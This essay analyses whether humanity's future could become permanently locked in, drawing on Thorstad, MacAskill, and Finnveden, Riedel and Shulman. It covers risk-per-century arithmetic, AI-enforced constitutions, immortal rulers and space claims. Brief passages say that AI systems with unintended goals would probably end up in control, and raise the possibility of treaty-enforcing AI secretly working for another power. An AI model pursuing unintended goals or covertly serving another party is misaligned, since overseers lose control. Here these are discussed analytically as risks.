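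Thorstad challenges the assumption that risk will fall in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). In the simplest version of his model, every century carries the same risk r. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

If the risk in each century, r, is one in six, the expected number of centuries survived is five. Removing all the risk from the coming century, but none from later ones, would raise that number to six. The gain is one century whatever the value of r, so getting safely through one dangerous century achieves little if the next is just as dangerous.

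The result changes completely if the risk falls.

| Risk of catastrophe per century | Expected centuries survived | Chance of surviving ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 forever | 5 | 16% |
| 1 in 6 for one century, then 1 in 100 | 83 | 76% |
| 1 in 6 for one century, then 1 in 10,000 | 8,300 | 83% |
| 1 in 6 for twenty centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 270 | 16% |

A very long future requires the risk to fall soon and by a large amount. Thorstad finds the usual reasons to expect this unconvincing. Settlements on other planets could survive an asteroid that hit the Earth, but they might not survive a hostile AI, and they could depend on supplies from Earth for centuries. Richer societies may spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued, but that may not be enough if the danger comes from new inventions, which richer societies also produce faster. People might become wiser, but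 there is little sign that this is happening fast enough to cut the risk a thousandfold.

One reply is that even a small chance of lasting safety matters a great deal. A 10% chance that the third row of the table is right would alone add about 830 centuries to the expected total. This is a good reason to care about surviving the transition, but it doesn't make lasting safety more likely.

A better reply is that the transition could produce the means to keep risk low. At technological maturity, no new weapons would appear. AI systems, which don't tire or die, could also watch for existing weapons and enforce a ban on them for thousands of years. If this is how the danger ends, at least one part of society has to stop changing, because the ban would protect people only while it lasted.

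### What lock-in means

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that such permanence is technically possible. Once AI can do any job as well and as cheaply as a person, they think, a dominant institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They call a feature of the world locked in when the range of likely long-run outcomes has become much smaller, which includes cases where rulers could change course but almost certainly won't.

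They claim only that this is possible and don't try to show that anyone will do it. The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and considers lasting effects of this kind reasonably likely within our lifetimes. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, which would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

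### Goals that machines preserve

Judges can't learn from a written constitution what its authors would have thought about a problem they never imagined. An AI that had learned the authors' views in detail could give an answer. Engineers can also copy software almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent and the computer goes with the majority, three copies reduce the chance of error to 0.03% and five copies reduce it to 0.001%. Copies on different continents would also survive any local disaster.

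MacAskill imagines a dominant power that trains an AI to understand its constitution and puts it in charge of robot soldiers and police. Officials periodically reload the original version to check whether the working copies' goals have changed.

This requires engineers to give an AI exactly the goal they want, which nobody can do reliably today. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, because it could use AI no more capable than people, spend as much as it liked on testing, and ban less reliable competitors. They think AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up in control if nobody solves the problem.

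The goals would also have to stay the same as the AI learns. Perfect copying doesn't guarantee this, because any AI that governs has to learn about the world, and if its goals are mixed up with its habits of thought, as people's seem to be, learning could change them. The institution could reset its systems often, have less experienced copies supervise the others, or let many copies with different experiences vote. Each method has drawbacks. An AI that is reset every week can't get to know a changing society, and a fresh copy must learn about the new world before it can apply old rules to it. By then it may disagree with the rules, and it can be hard to tell whether its goals have drifted or it has understood something new.

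A regime that feared such changes could ban the ideas that cause them, or stop research altogether. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth if it gave up economic growth and new technology. In that case the rulers would stop growth to keep their values fixed, rather than society settling because growth had already slowed.

### Rulers who don't die

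Governments that nothing else could change have often changed when their leaders died. Bryan Caplan thinks that the need to replace dead leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. That source of change might disappear if medicine ended ageing or rulers could copy their minds onto computers. MacAskill gives the example of a Stalin who fills the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself.

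For this to work, the ruler must also survive threats other than ageing. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most rulers lose power to coups, revolts, elections or invasions. Immortality therefore adds little to a ruler's time in power unless loyal machines have already made rebellion hopeless.

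The copies would also have to cooperate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people are partly selfish, so copies of one person could fight one another. A government run by copies of Stalin therefore seems less stable than MacAskill suggests, unless someone edited their ambitions first.

MacAskill expects people to be able to change their own beliefs and desires precisely. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself unable to doubt. Governments or parents could also choose the values of the next generation, and companies could choose those of AI systems. Values could then persist across generations even if people still died, and a dictator would not need to watch citizens designed to agree with him. But a ruler who can rewrite his own mind can also do so badly, or come to want something new before he makes his values permanent.

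### An end to outside competition

Foreigners have brought down many regimes that could control their own people. Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their local allies after about a century. Caplan thinks communist officials lost faith partly because they could see that people in the West were richer and happier. A world government would have no neighbours to conquer it or to show its officials that people lived better elsewhere.

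One group would first need a lead so large that nobody could stop it. MacAskill thinks an explosion in AI capability could turn a small lead into a decisive one, because the leader would also be improving fastest. The lead would have to last long enough for the group to build up its army, and nuclear-armed rivals would have to hesitate to stop it or fail when they tried. Amodei fears they might, since a much more capable AI could perhaps find their submarines or disable their warning satellites. If several powers stay roughly equal, they will keep competing, but they could still fix some rules together by building AI systems that enforce a treaty, provided each power can check that the systems aren't secretly working for another.

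The group would then have to prevent revolts. In 2022, chips with about as much processing power as a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour to rent, so an AI guard that watched one person day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year if the software had existed. If prices fell a hundredfold, it would cost about $880. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think so much surveillance would be unnecessary, because a dominant institution would mainly have to control weapons and unauthorised space travel.

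### First claims in space

Whoever reaches the stars first might keep them for good. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the most powerful groups at the time of the launch would own nearly everything, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

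Such claims last only if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer. Castles gave defenders a similar advantage until attackers had good cannons. The advantage would have to survive every later invention, so it is more plausible at technological maturity, when few inventions remain. The owners would also have to pass their territory on to heirs or machines that shared their aims. Radio messages take thousands of years to cross the galaxy, so a founder couldn't correct a distant colony whose aims drifted. Hanson has argued that colonies would vary and compete, and that those best at spreading would win. In that case, early claims might determine who first owned the stars, but not what the owners' descendants valued.

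An early version of this issue may arise closer to Earth. In a Forethought interview, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. They ask whether the country could use this lead to keep rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back.

### Ten years at a time

A government wouldn't need all these technologies at once. MacAskill suggests that leaders who were secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

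The argument works only if the regime's risk of losing power falls quickly enough. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next 20, and continues to halve in each later stage, with each stage twice as long as the last. The regime then has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. But if the risk stays at 10% per stage, the regime has only a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and it will certainly fall eventually. Better surveillance could reduce the risk from stage to stage, while succession disputes or mistakes that nobody dares to report could keep it high.

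Past regimes did not last, which suggests that future ones won't either. MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't imply constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then comes to rest. But we know that the ball loses energy to friction, and it is unclear whether anything similar happens to societies. His best evidence is that specific causes of change, such as death, invention and foreign conquest, could disappear. He has to assume that most of them disappear at roughly the same time and that no new ones replace them.

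He also suggests that the founders of the United States may have fixed some of their values for a very long time, if AI systems come to enforce a version of them. But the Constitution has lasted nearly 240 years partly because Americans could amend it. It originally protected slavery, which Americans abolished by amendment after fighting a civil war over it. An institution may last longest if it can give up some of what its founders wanted, so creating one is a poor way to preserve exactly what they wanted.

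Another argument for lock-in is that a society only has to enter a permanent state once. If there were a 0.1% chance of this each year, the chance would be 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 5,000 years. This assumes that the state is permanent. If a locked-in society also had a 0.1% chance each year of starting to change again, society would be locked in only about half the time in the long run.

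People also have to want permanence and agree on what to make permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider disagreement a bigger obstacle than cost, and admit that perhaps almost nobody would choose an institution they couldn't change later. But fast change could push rulers towards lock-in. If AI made political and military events happen ten times as fast, a leader with 40 years to live would face 400 years' worth of wars and coups. Even a leader who cared only about her own survival might build institutions far more stable than any that exist today, and making them last much longer might then take few extra resources.

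### Would it be good to settle?

Ord wants humanity to reach safety and then spend perhaps centuries working out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the "long reflection". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also see benefits in some stability, such as protecting basic rights or stopping anyone from locking in something worse. They suggest an institution that can change only through a few approved methods, such as democratic votes or moral argument.

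Hanson thinks the long reflection is a terrible idea. Many small choices add up to changes that nobody can reverse, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would take a world government far stronger than one that only banned certain weapons. Such a government might never decide that the reflection was over. Deutsch objects to static societies more generally, because a society that stops changing keeps its errors.

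MacAskill mainly fears a permanent mistake. He thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be cruel, and that a ruler who never has to answer critics has little reason to improve his views. Fixed values could be a disaster even without a dictator. If Europeans in 1700 had been able to design their children's morals, many would have made sure their descendants accepted slavery and the burning of heretics, and would have thought this an act of care. People today may hold views that are just as wrong.

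Ord and MacAskill disagree less than this suggests, because both want to prevent catastrophe and keep other choices open. But both aims may require the same machinery. AI systems strong enough to stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon could probably also stop anyone from changing the government. Whether stability is good therefore depends on what the machines enforce and who can give them new instructions. A ban on engineered plagues could last for a million years without doing much harm, but a ban on criticising it would prevent people from finding out whether it was still necessary.

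### Brief and permanent at once

Suppose growth speeds up in 2035, peaks at 30% a year and is back to 3% by 2045. In 2042, one alliance has a decisive lead in AI, and its leaders agree on who may own weapons, robot factories and other star systems. They have AI systems enforce the agreement. An economist in 2200 would be right to say that the singularity was over in ten years, because that decade raised the level of output but not the long-run growth rate. A historian would also be right to say that it had changed the world for good, because the rules of 2042 still determined who held power.

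Conversely, growth could stay at 30% while rival countries and companies kept overtaking one another, so that no government or set of values lasted long. Economists would then record a permanent effect on growth, but historians would find that only the fast growth had lasted.

In the scenario with the agreement, the years that mattered most for the distant future came before growth slowed. Anyone who wanted different rules had to object by 2042, when most people were busy looking for new jobs and getting used to the latest machines.
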